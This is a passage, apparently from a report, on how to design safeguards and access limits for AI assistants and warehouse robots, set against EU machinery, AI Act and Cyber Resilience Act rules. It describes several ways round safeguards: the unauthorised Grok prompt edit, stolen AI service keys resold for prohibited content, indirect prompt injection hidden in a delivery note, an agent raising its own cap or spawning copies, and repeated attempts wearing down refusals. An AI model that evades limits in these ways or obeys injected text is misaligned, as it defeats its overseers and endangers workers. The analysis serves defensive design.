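The administrator can also choose the model version. As with the vehicle's software for detecting people, a new model may behave differently even if the prompt and filter stay the same. Tool permissions determine which other systems the assistant can use and with what rights, and logging settings determine what it records.

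Limits on an AI agent's spending and actions need to cover the total as well as each action, because an agent that may spend 50 euros an order can spend 10,000 euros on 200 orders. Some services leave such limits to the customer. OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance let AI agents trade on users' accounts with no loss limits except those users set themselves. It would be safer to start with a low cap that the user has to raise deliberately.

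The developer that trains the model, the business customer that builds a service on it, and the user who types requests share control over these settings. Sometimes another company hosts the model, as Microsoft does for OpenAI's models. The division of control varies between services.

| Setting | Developer or host | Business customer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Writes it for its own chatbot | Writes it for its own service | Can't edit it, but can type text that works against it |
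| Filter threshold | Sets the permitted range | Chooses a value in that range | No access |
| Model version | Releases and retires versions | Chooses among those on offer | Sometimes chooses from a menu |
| Tool permissions | Decides what kinds of tool the model can use | Grants tools and accounts | May approve single actions |
| Spending and action limits | Caps the traffic of each account | Caps each service or agent | May set a lower cap |
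| Logging | Keeps its own records | Decides what its service records | May delete the visible chat history |

As with the vehicle's hard limits, customers and users should be able to tighten any setting, but loosen it only within the range that the party above them allows. The developer has nobody above it, so its own staff are the hardest group to restrain through design.

### The change to Grok's prompt

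At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then gave users answers about "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The next day, xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy, and had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. xAI called the change unauthorised and reversed it. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* notes that the company did not disclose who was responsible.

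Whoever edited the prompt evidently had the technical means to do so, but not xAI's permission. The edit may not have overridden a safety function, since making a chatbot raise a political topic doesn't switch off a filter. But the prompt is still relevant to safety, because a chatbot's prompt may also include instructions for responding to a user who mentions suicide, and a person who can add instructions without review can also delete them.

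xAI didn't explain how the review was circumvented. In general, a review is easy to skip if it is only a step that staff are supposed to take before the live service loads whatever text is in place. The service can instead refuse any prompt that lacks valid signatures from its author and a reviewer, as the warehouse vehicle refuses a command without two signatures. With that rule, one person could not have changed the prompt alone at 3:15 in the morning.

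In the statement, which IT-Online quotes, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It also promised to add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI did publish the prompts. This lets outsiders criticise the wording, but they can't tell from a file on GitHub whether the live service uses the same text. The second promise concerns an internal process, which outsiders can't inspect either.

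The third, a team meant to catch bad answers at any hour, looks weak given what followed. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, some praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code upstream of the model. The update had been live for 16 hours, which is a long time under constant monitoring. xAI did not describe it as unauthorised, so the episode doesn't show that anybody evaded the new checks. If reviewers did see the update, they missed what it would do.

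xAI had also had a warning before May. The Decoder reports that the company gave a similar explanation for an incident in February, when it blamed a former OpenAI employee. Even if that was true, the company decides whether one employee can change the prompt alone, and after February it could foresee that somebody might.

### Stolen customer keys

A business customer's software usually identifies itself to a hosted model with a key, a long secret string. Anyone who copies the key can use the model as that customer.

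In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group that collected customer credentials exposed in public sources and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The group altered what the services could do and resold access to them, along with instructions for producing prohibited content such as non-consensual sexual images of celebrities. Some members built the tools, others sold them, and others used them. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

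These are Microsoft's allegations as plaintiff, and it understandably does not explain how the group bypassed its safeguards. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. Microsoft considers the lawsuit a powerful deterrent because members began to blame one another in online chats and in emails to its lawyers. Their reaction is good evidence that the lawsuit alarmed them, but it does little to show that the trade in stolen access stopped.

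The customers were partly at fault for leaving their credentials exposed but, as with a factory password, the designer of the service decides how much a thief can do with them. A key for sending requests to the model should not allow changes to the filter. The host can make keys expire quickly or accept them only from the customer's own servers. It can also monitor for unusual use. If a key normally used for 2,000 requests a day from Denmark is used for 200,000 from twelve countries, the host should suspend it and check with the customer.

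A minimum filter level that customers can't lower protects people even after an account is stolen, because the thief can't lower it either. It also gets in the way of legitimate work. For example, a firm that removes violent posts from a social network needs a model that will process violent text. The host can review such a firm and loosen the filter for its account alone. That makes the account more attractive to thieves, so it is a good candidate for stronger login checks.

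### Why an agent needs its own account

The quickest way to connect an AI warehouse assistant to fleet software is to give the assistant a supervisor's login. The software then can't distinguish the assistant from the supervisor, so it logs the assistant's commands under her name, and the company can't revoke the assistant's access without revoking hers.

An agent also acts on text written by strangers. If somebody hides an instruction in a delivery note that the assistant reads to find out which pallets are arriving, the model may treat it as a request from the supervisor. This is indirect prompt injection, which ETSI lists among the security risks that distinguish AI from ordinary software. The sender needs no password because the assistant uses its own.

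The assistant should therefore have its own identity, with fewer rights than the person it works for. The rights it can use on a given task are those that appear in three sets at once:

R = U ∩ A ∩ T

Here U is what the user may do, A is what the assistant's account may do, and T is what the task requires. Suppose a supervisor may send vehicles anywhere, lower speed limits and stop the whole fleet. The assistant's account may send vehicles and lower speed limits, but not stop the fleet. Clearing aisle 6 involves vehicles 14 and 15 for the next 20 minutes. During that time, the assistant can only send those two vehicles elsewhere or lower their speed limits.

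Leaving out any of the three sets creates a security gap. Without U, a clerk who may only check batteries could ask the assistant to move a vehicle. Without A, the assistant would have any of the supervisor's rights that a task seemed to require. If she asked it to deal with a spill, stopping all forty vehicles might count as part of the task, and a forged delivery note could trigger the stop. Without T, a forged note could send any vehicle in the building to the wrong place, even if the assistant's task was only to clear aisle 6.

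A separate identity adds another credential that someone could steal. The fleet software can reduce that risk by issuing each task a new credential that expires after 20 minutes.

The assistant must also have no permission to change its own limits. Suppose it may send 20 commands an hour and a supervisor asks it to clear the whole loading bay, which takes 35. If the assistant can edit the cap, it may raise it without malice, simply to finish the job, so the cap effectively doesn't limit what it can do.

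An assistant capped at 20 commands an hour can get round the cap without editing it. If it can start copies of itself and each copy has its own allowance, ten assistants can send 200 commands an hour, so the software should count commands per task, not per copy. The assistant could also create a new account, edit the file that holds the permissions, or click "approve" in a browser where the supervisor is still logged in. Approvals should therefore come from a device the assistant can't operate, such as the supervisor's hardware key.

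Some companies will find this too restrictive, since they buy agents to avoid approving things. Much of the extra work disappears if the assistant can prepare a change and a person only has to sign it. As with people's own changes to the vehicles, the company can require signatures only for changes that loosen a limit. For other changes, it is enough to cap how many are made.

### The hijacked AI tool at Binance

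On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.34 billion in digital assets from Binance. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) gives the exchange's account of how the attackers prepared.

In June an engineer who maintained Binance's wallet systems installed a tampered program while looking for an AI coding tool. The security team noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned his role and his colleagues' names. In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and persuaded him to run malicious code on his work computer as part of an assessment. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' computers, including the first engineer's replacement. On the first engineer's computer they found a token that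 let them deploy software. Nine days later they used his stolen credentials to start a program that reached the service which signs Binance's transactions.

The FBI blamed North Korea for the hack, and the North Korean leader's sister rejected the accusation, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). Binance said it had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the assets, and it promised to cover its users' losses.

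The lesson depends on what rights the AI tool held, which Binance hasn't made public. If the tool ran with the rights of the engineer whose computer the attackers controlled, they already had those rights through the computer and might not have needed the tool. If it could reach colleagues' computers that this engineer couldn't, it gave the attackers rights the engineer never had, which is the gap left by omitting U. The attackers used the tool to get from one engineer to two others, which makes the second possibility plausible but doesn't prove it.

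The AI tool was one of several steps in the attack. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that every other step was conventional, including "an over-broad deployment permission", and that none of those steps required a model. He seems right about how much the other steps mattered, because the deployment token and the signing service gave the attackers access to the money, and better limits on the AI tool would have left both in place.

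The signing service also resembles a console that accepts any command from a valid account. The attackers used it to give their own program partial control over one of Binance's wallets without stealing the wallet's private key. The loss might have been smaller if the signing service had enforced an hourly withdrawal limit that no engineer's account could change.

Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). The Block adds that Binance expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. These repairs address the right area, but Binance is keeping some of them private, and outside reviewers have not yet reported.

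### The ETSI and UK baseline

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. ETSI used the same approach in a technical specification, TS 104 223, which has 13 principles and 72 provisions covering an AI system from design to disposal (ETSI, 2025). The European standard EN 304 223 succeeded it in December 2025. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the new standard builds on the UK code, and the government is to update the code to match.

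The documents assign duties by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and system operators deploy it in their own organisation. One company can be both, as xAI is with Grok. The warehouse company is a system operator, and if it writes the prompt and connects the assistant to the fleet software itself, it is probably a developer too.

Under the UK code, developers should keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration that affects how the system works. They should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. They should also help operators adapt to model changes, for example by offering early access to a new version. This would give the warehouse company time to test its prompt and filter on the new model before losing access to the old one.

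System operators have to log what the system and its users do, and should analyse those logs for unexpected behaviour. Both roles should give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and assess the risk of each permission. When the system is an agent, this is the most important duty.

A company could follow all this and still have a prompt that one person can change. An audit log would have recorded the edit to Grok's prompt without stopping it. The provision on permissions is more useful, because it would require somebody at the warehouse to justify giving the assistant a supervisor's login. But a baseline is meant for both recipe chatbots and agents that move machines, so it's reasonable that it leaves dual approval and hard limits to the designer.

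ETSI has a separate specification, TS 104 033, for the computing platforms that hosted models run on. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) lists least privilege, secure logging and a ban on remote access to root-level accounts among the specification's requirements. The ban would stop an intruder from logging in remotely with full control of the host's servers. It does little to protect the prompt and the filter threshold, because customers change those through an ordinary web console.

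### Whether trained refusals count as independent

Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. If refusals were an independent safety function, a stolen key or a weakened filter would matter much less.

A model's trained refusals are arguably a hard limit, like the vehicle's v_hard, the speed limit that no console user can raise. The refusals are part of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and a customer's console gives no access to the weights. A thief with the customer's key can loosen the filter as far as its range allows and rewrite the system prompt, but the model will still refuse many requests. A model can also recognise a dangerous request in wording that nobody anticipated, which a list of forbidden words cannot do.

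The case against treating a language model's refusals as an independent safety control is stronger than the case for it. A warehouse vehicle has one controller to drive it and a separate one to stop it, whereas a language model uses the same weights to produce both answers and refusals from the same text. Wording that misleads the model about the purpose of a request therefore undermines both. Changing the model version also changes the refusals. Some hosts let customers train a model further on their own examples, which can weaken its refusals, so permission to do this should be treated as a safety-relevant setting.

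Repeated attempts can also get past a model's refusals, but not past a hard limit. If one disguised request in 1,000 gets past the refusal and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 2,000 attempts has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). The vehicle would still be limited to 1.7 metres per second after 2,000 requests to drive at 3.

Trained refusals are therefore not independent under the definition that applies to the vehicle. They are still a useful layer, particularly behind a filter that runs as a separate program, because some texts that get past one will not get past the other. But a filter built from the same model may miss the same texts, and a single administrator who can change both the filter and the model version can defeat both safeguards.

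For agents, the designer can put the independent check in the tool, just as the vehicle's safety controller independently checks speed. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly advise keeping language models out of safety decisions in industrial plants. In the warehouse, the model's refusals then add protection, but the safety of people in the aisle doesn't depend on them.

A service that only produces text has no separate safety controller behind it, as a machine can. Engineers can calculate a machine's stopping distance, but they have no formula for telling a chemistry lesson from instructions for a poison, and the text can cause harm as soon as somebody reads it. The developer has to rely on several imperfect layers of protection, so it is more important that no single employee, customer key or agent can loosen all of them.

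## EU rules for machinery and AI systems

The EU's machinery regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. From then, a maker that sells the warehouse vehicle in the EU must design it to withstand foreseeable attacks on its controls. Two other EU laws may apply to the vehicle or to the services connected to it. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers the security of almost any product that contains software.

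In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's timetable and its relation to machinery.

| Date | Law | What starts |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act | Ban on AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery regulation | Safety requirements for new machines |
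| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | Requirements for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | All remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act and machinery regulation | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, including machinery |

Dealers may keep selling vehicles that the maker put on the market under the old directive, so some customers will buy unused vehicles in 2027 that meet only the old rules.

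### Connections, critical software and evidence

Annex III of the European Union's machinery regulation lists the essential health and safety requirements. Section 1.1.9 covers "protection against corruption", which here means the unwanted alteration of software or data. It first requires that connecting another device to a machine, or letting a remote device communicate with it, does not lead to a hazardous situation. This applies to consoles, update services and technicians' laptops. The requirement has no qualifier such as "reasonably", so on a literal reading a maker breaks it if any console command can make a vehicle hit somebody.

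The next requirement is less strict. The maker must identify the software and data critical to meeting the safety requirements and protect them "adequately" against accidental or intentional corruption. On the warehouse vehicle, these would include the program that stops it for people, the detection distance, the braking rate and the wheel diameter. Hardware that gives access to critical software, such as a network module or a service port, also needs adequate protection. The requirement applies whoever makes the change, including a careless clerk, the maker's own technician or an intruder.

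The vehicle must also be able to show, at any time and in an easily accessible form, which software it has installed for safe operation. It must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, "legitimate or illegitimate", and of any change to its configuration. This includes cases where the maker's engineer logs in to repair something and changes a file. Yarbo's hidden support login would be very hard to reconcile with this section.

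The regulation excludes household appliances that EU rules on electrical or radio equipment already cover, so it probably doesn't apply to Shark's robot vacuums. It also excludes machinery specially designed for military or police use, which may include some versions of Ghost Robotics' Vision 60.

### Foreseeable attacks and fixed limits

Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. An attack on a default password is clearly a reasonably foreseeable attempt.

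The section also requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. Under Annex III, "operator" includes anyone who installs, adjusts, maintains or repairs the machine, so a technician at the manufacturer's support desk probably counts.

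Combining a speed limit of 2 metres per second with a 2-metre detection distance would break this rule. A warning on the screen wouldn't be enough, because the regulation requires the design to prevent such a change. A vehicle that learns to shorten its own detection distance may do so only within the limits the maker has assessed.

The maker can still loosen a limit in a later software release if its risk assessment supports the new value. This is sensible, but it leaves the update service as the only lawful way to change a limit remotely. The requirements on foreseeable attacks and critical software therefore matter most for that service.

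Under further requirements, machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times so that they stay safe. A designer who allows new safety software only when someone turns a key at the vehicle can meet the correction requirement in a warehouse, where staff are always near. At a site that takes a day to reach, the phrase "at all times" supports including a remote way to correct the machine, or at least to stop it.

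### What a remote supervisor may do

The European Union's regulation has separate requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, such as the warehouse vehicle. Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information and only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The function must allow these actions only while the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.

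The remote supervisor therefore can't move vehicle 14 if its scanner fails while it is blocking a fire exit. Somebody on the floor has to move it in maintenance mode. The supervisor can't change the speed limit either. The section doesn't forbid a separate console for settings, and the rules on corruption would make little sense if machines had no such connections. But the designer should separate supervision from changes to settings, with a different account for each.

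The control system must also perform the safety functions by itself, even when it is carrying out a supervisor's order. If the supervisor presses "start" while a packer is standing in front of the vehicle, the vehicle must not move. This comes close to legally requiring the safety functions to be independent of the remote channel, though it doesn't require separate hardware.

The section requires that machinery "shall not be able to operate" if the supervisory function "is not active". This could cause trouble if a lost connection makes the function inactive, even when the vehicle could safely finish its trip alone. The regulation defines the function as "non permanent" surveillance, which suggests that short gaps are acceptable. A cautious designer could let the vehicle finish its current trip but prevent it from starting another until the connection returns.

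### How long the records last

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation requires a log of interventions, and of safety software versions uploaded after the sale, to be kept for five years after each upload. For self-evolving machines, data on how the safety software reached its decisions must be kept for one year after collection. The AI Act requires logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months.

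| Record | Minimum period | Example on the warehouse vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions and safety software versions | Five years | Someone installs a new program for the safety controller |
| Decisions of safety software on self-evolving machines | One year | The camera model decides that an object is not a person |
| Events in a high-risk AI system | Six months | The system records an operating fault |

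Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle to keeping these records. If the vehicle's camera model makes ten decisions a second for 16 hours a day, and each record takes 50 bytes, a year of records comes to about 10.5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Keeping the images behind each decision would take far more space, but the regulation requires "data on the safety related decision-making process" without specifying how much that includes, so the maker has to work it out.

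Both machinery logs exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This wording leaves unclear whether an injured worker's lawyer may use them too. The retention periods also end well before the ten years in which the product liability directive generally allows claims, so a manufacturer that deletes its records as soon as permitted may lose evidence it needs to defend itself.

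### Four articles of the AI Act

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems partly overlap with the machinery rules. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or somebody has substantially modified it. Unlike section 1.1.9 of the machinery rules, the article mainly concerns how the system operates and doesn't specifically mention evidence of tampering.

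Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to disregard or override its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Overriding the output is a safeguard when a model recommends job applicants, but when a model detects people in front of a vehicle, it could mean driving on after the model has detected someone. A designer should therefore let the overseer stop a vehicle that the model would let drive, but not use the override to drive a vehicle that the model has stopped.

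Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The article mentions attacks on the training data and inputs crafted to make the model err. An employee who edits a system prompt without permission, as somebody did with Grok in 2025, isn't clearly a third party. The machinery rules are wider here because they cover corruption of critical software by anyone.

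Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties. A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. A company also becomes a provider if it changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

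The warehouse's AI assistant, which moves vehicles on request, is probably not high-risk under the Act's list of uses. But the list includes allocating work on the basis of individual behaviour. If the warehouse company merely rewrote the assistant's prompt so that it also assigned jobs to packers according to how fast each had worked, the company would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems as a provider from 2 December 2027.

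A customer that turned an AI assistant into a high-risk system would take on the provider's duties and need help from the firm that built the assistant. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, that firm must supply enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, and it can now be fined if it does not. The firm is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many providers will presumably include this restriction in their terms, and customers who ignore it will have to meet their new duties without the original provider's documentation.

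Most hosted chatbots aren't high-risk, so Articles 12, 14 and 15 don't apply to their safety settings, but a new prohibition does. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not market an AI system that can foreseeably and reproducibly make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the amending regulation's recitals, examples of safeguards include refusal training, prompt guardrails, output filters and abuse detection, and providers should correct ways around them. Microsoft's 2024 lawsuit over stolen access involved such images, and a filter that anyone with a customer's key could switch off would now be difficult to defend as adequate.

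### Machinery leaves the AI Act's direct requirements

The AI Act originally applied its high-risk requirements directly to AI safety components in machines, alongside the machinery rules. The EU's amending regulation moved machinery to another part of the Act's Annex I, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply. The Commission must instead add the relevant requirements to Annex III of the machinery regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that legislators empower it to adopt. These rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as logging, oversight and cybersecurity, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

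Article 25 is not among the provisions that the delegated acts must reflect. Machinery therefore keeps its own, narrower definition of a substantial modification. A change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

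The warehouse company might replace the maker's person-detection model with its own, which misses people who are crouching. If making the vehicle safe again would require a second scanner wired into the safety controller, the change is probably substantial, which would make the company the manufacturer. If retraining the model would be enough, the change may not count as substantial, even though it has made the vehicle more dangerous. A private owner who modifies a mower for personal use does not become a manufacturer under the regulation.

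Critics of the move can point to its timing. The high-risk requirements for products were due in August 2027 and will now come a year later. For machinery, the AI Act would have applied automatically on its date, but now the requirements will exist only if the Commission writes them in time, and Parliament or the Council can still block them. The EU justified the delay partly by the late arrival of standards and national authorities, so the Commission could plausibly be late too. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, accepts that the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but adds that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

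Industry argues that two laws were going to regulate the same component. A maker of a camera that detects people would have had to satisfy the AI Act for the component and then the machinery rules for the whole vehicle, possibly with conflicting interpretations. According to EUROGIP, one conformity assessment will now be enough in principle. The legislators accepted that the overlap was a problem and instructed the Commission to keep protection consistent with the AI Act.

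The industry seems right about the structure, because a vehicle's safety depends on how the camera, the brakes and the controller work together, and a machinery inspector is better placed to judge that than an inspector who looks only at the model. The critics seem right that relying on rules nobody has written yet is risky. In the meantime, the machinery regulation's own requirements on learning, logs and foreseeable attacks, which apply from January 2027, partly fill the gap.

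The machinery regulation requires an outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", but it doesn't define that phrase. A model that keeps adapting in use clearly qualifies, while one that the maker trained once and then froze arguably doesn't. Because the AI Act's high-risk class for products also depends on whether the product needs an outside assessment, a maker could argue that its frozen model falls outside both sets of rules. That would be an odd result, since a frozen model can fail to detect a crouching person just as easily.

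### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to the vehicle as a product with digital elements. It also covers remote data processing that the maker designed and that the product needs for one of its functions, which would include the vehicle's cloud console.

Under the security requirements in Annex I of the Act, a product must prevent unauthorised access through suitable controls, such as authentication and the management of identities and permissions, and must report possible unauthorised access. It must also protect commands, programs and configuration against changes "not authorised by the user". This wording bears on the dispute over Yarbo's support login because it gives the user, not the maker, the right to authorise changes.

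The product must also reach the market with a secure default configuration, and the user must be able to reset it to its original state. This would rule out shipping every robot with the same known password, and a factory reset would have to restore a secure state. A maker and a business customer may agree otherwise only for a tailor-made product. For a standard model, it would no longer be enough for MiR to advise integrators in writing to consider changing insecure defaults.

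The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates. Where applicable, these must install automatically by default, and users must be able to postpone them or opt out. Automatic installation suits a mower better than a pallet truck, because someone has to test an update on the truck first. The Act's recitals recognise that automatic updates may be unsuitable in industrial settings, so a vehicle that downloads new safety software but installs it only when someone turns a key should be acceptable.

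The maker must handle vulnerabilities for a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. This period must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Five years of support would be hard to justify for a vehicle with an expected life of 12 years.

The reporting duty already applies, including to products sold before the Act. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix is available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents. The maker must also tell affected users.

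The reporting duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the owner's permission. Makris's demonstration probably wouldn't have triggered it, because the mower's owner had consented. A maker in Yarbo's position would still have to deal with the flaw under rules that apply from December 2027, but it wouldn't have to report it to the authorities within a day.

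The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to Industrial Vehicle Technology International's *What the new cyber security regulations mean for OEMs*. Standards to help manufacturers comply have only begun to appear, with the first published on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

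The machinery rules on corruption and control systems start to apply almost eleven months before most of the Cyber Resilience Act, and manufacturers have objected to this order. According to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April, many position papers contained requests for a delay so that both laws would start together. The Commission did not foresee a delay, and a manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B".

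Redesigning a vehicle's security twice in one year would be a real burden, but much of the work is the same. Sylvie Mbayin, who leads product cyber security at Danfoss Power Solutions, told Industrial Vehicle Technology International that her company concentrates on the Cyber Resilience Act because meeting it also helps with the other laws. Makers have also had the text of the machinery regulation since June 2023, though they have a stronger case when they complain that the standard for it is late.

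### The standard EN 50742

A harmonised standard is a technical standard written at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. EN 50742, *Protection against corruption*, is meant to provide that presumption for section 1.1.9 and for the parts of section 1.2.1 on malicious attempts and the tracing log. It doesn't cover the ban on hazardous changes to settings, so a maker will have to show compliance with that ban separately.

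CENELEC, the European body for electrotechnical standards, sent out a draft standard for comment in December 2025. The Commission's minutes gave October 2026 as the target for publication and recorded a hope that the standard would be cited before January 2027. On 5 October 2026 the final draft was still in its closing vote, according to *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software.

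The timing matters because it can determine who assesses the product. For most machines, including an ordinary driverless truck, the manufacturer assesses its own product and signs a declaration. For certain safety products, such as devices that detect people and the logic units in safety controllers, the manufacturer may do this only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. According to the European Commission's minutes, missing cybersecurity standards can make a notified body necessary. If the citation comes late, the firms that supply the vehicle's scanner and safety controller may have to wait for an outside assessment, while the vehicle's maker does not.

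IBF Solutions describes the method in three steps. The maker first identifies the critical assets, which are the software, data and interfaces that would affect safety if altered. It then analyses the threats, comparing what an attacker can do with the effort an attack would take. Finally, it combines the likelihood of a successful attack with the severity of the harm to choose a security level.

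Under CENELEC's draft, designers must judge likelihood by how likely an attack is to succeed, given the attacker's capability, the time available and how exposed the machine is. They must not consider how likely somebody is to choose the machine as a target, because nobody can predict that. They therefore cannot dismiss the risk by arguing that a machine such as a pallet truck is an unlikely target.

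Each safety function then gets a safety-related security level, or SRSL.

| Level | When it applies | Who may change safety software or settings | How the machine checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRSL0 | The safety function is completely isolated | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |
| SRSL1 | An attack could succeed only in very specific circumstances | Anyone who has authenticated and has authorisation | At start-up, for example with a checksum |
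| SRSL2 | An attack has a reasonable chance of occurring | The same as for SRSL1 | At start-up and periodically, and it verifies the origin of new software |
| SRSL3 | An attack is highly likely or almost certain | Uniquely identified users and devices with specific privileges | With cryptography, at start-up and periodically, and it rejects altered or replayed messages |

If the possible harm is reversible, the maker may choose one level lower in some cases.

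Makers that already work with IEC 62443 can use those standards instead. This option, called Approach B, requires them to follow the standards' development process and meet a fixed selection of technical requirements, mostly at security level 2. Approach A, the standard's own method, scales the protection to the machine, so the two approaches may lead to different designs for the same vehicle. Approach B's requirements are much the same whether the vehicle is on the internet or on a closed network, though the general duty to assess threats applies to both. Neither approach requires two people to approve a change.

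### Applying the standard to the warehouse vehicle

The vehicle's critical assets include the safety controller's program, its hard limits, the detection distance, the stored braking rate and the wheel sensor's calibration. The interfaces are the wireless network, the console, the update service, the support connection and any USB port.

The console is on the internet, so an attacker can try to break in at any time from anywhere. The result could be irreversible harm, such as a crushed foot or a death. CENELEC's draft lists an internet connection as a typical case for SRSL3, and the function that stops the vehicle for people should have that level. The hard-wired contact strip on the bumper has no outside interface and can stay at SRSL0.

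The level can affect whether the vehicle accepts the two managers' changes to the speed and the detection distance. At SRSL1, the vehicle must check incoming values against defined boundaries, so it could accept 2 metres per second and 2 metres because each is within its own range. SRSL3 requires "strict, context-aware validation", which a careful designer would read as checking the two values together. The regulation prohibits the dangerous combination at any level, so a maker that relied only on SRSL1 would still break the law.

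Security measures also must not slow the safety function. If a cryptographic check on scanner messages adds 0.1 seconds to the reaction time, a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second needs 2.53 metres to stop instead of 2.33. The maker has to include this delay when setting the detection distance.

The draft requires the log to show only the type of intervention, the order of events (for example, through time stamps) and any deletion of the log. The log can contain a checksum instead of the changed settings. It could therefore show that someone changed the safety configuration at 10:12 without showing who did it or what the old value was. The vehicle wouldn't have to record refused commands. A maker that wants to reconstruct an accident should also record who changed the settings and what the values were.

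The draft covers the machine's interfaces to external systems and services, but not those systems and services themselves. The standard would therefore cover how vehicle 14 handles a command from the console, while the maker's protection of the console is mostly left to the Cyber Resilience Act.

The draft also states that vulnerabilities can't create new hazards and can only weaken the protection against known ones. This is reasonable for one vehicle, because the risk assessment already covers a collision, but less convincing for a fleet. An intruder could use ordinary commands to make forty vehicles stop in front of every fire exit at once, which random faults would practically never do. A maker that starts only from the hazards of a single machine may miss this hazard.

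### What "adequately protected" leaves open

The machinery regulation requires adequate protection of critical software and resistance to reasonably foreseeable attempted attacks. Annex III also accepts that the state of the art may not allow a maker to meet every objective, in which case the design must come as close as possible. Mbayin's summary for Industrial Vehicle Technology International is stricter than the text, because it says a cyber attack can never disable, bypass or manipulate a safety function, though that is a good aim for a designer.

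The European Union's regulation doesn't specify how to judge whether a control is "adequately" protected, and section 1.1.9 doesn't mention cost. British and Australian law requires what is reasonably practicable, which lets a duty holder take cost into account. An EU maker can probably still argue that a measure was out of proportion to the risk, since the whole annex is based on a risk assessment. That argument would be weak if the measure was cheap and the possible injury was fatal.

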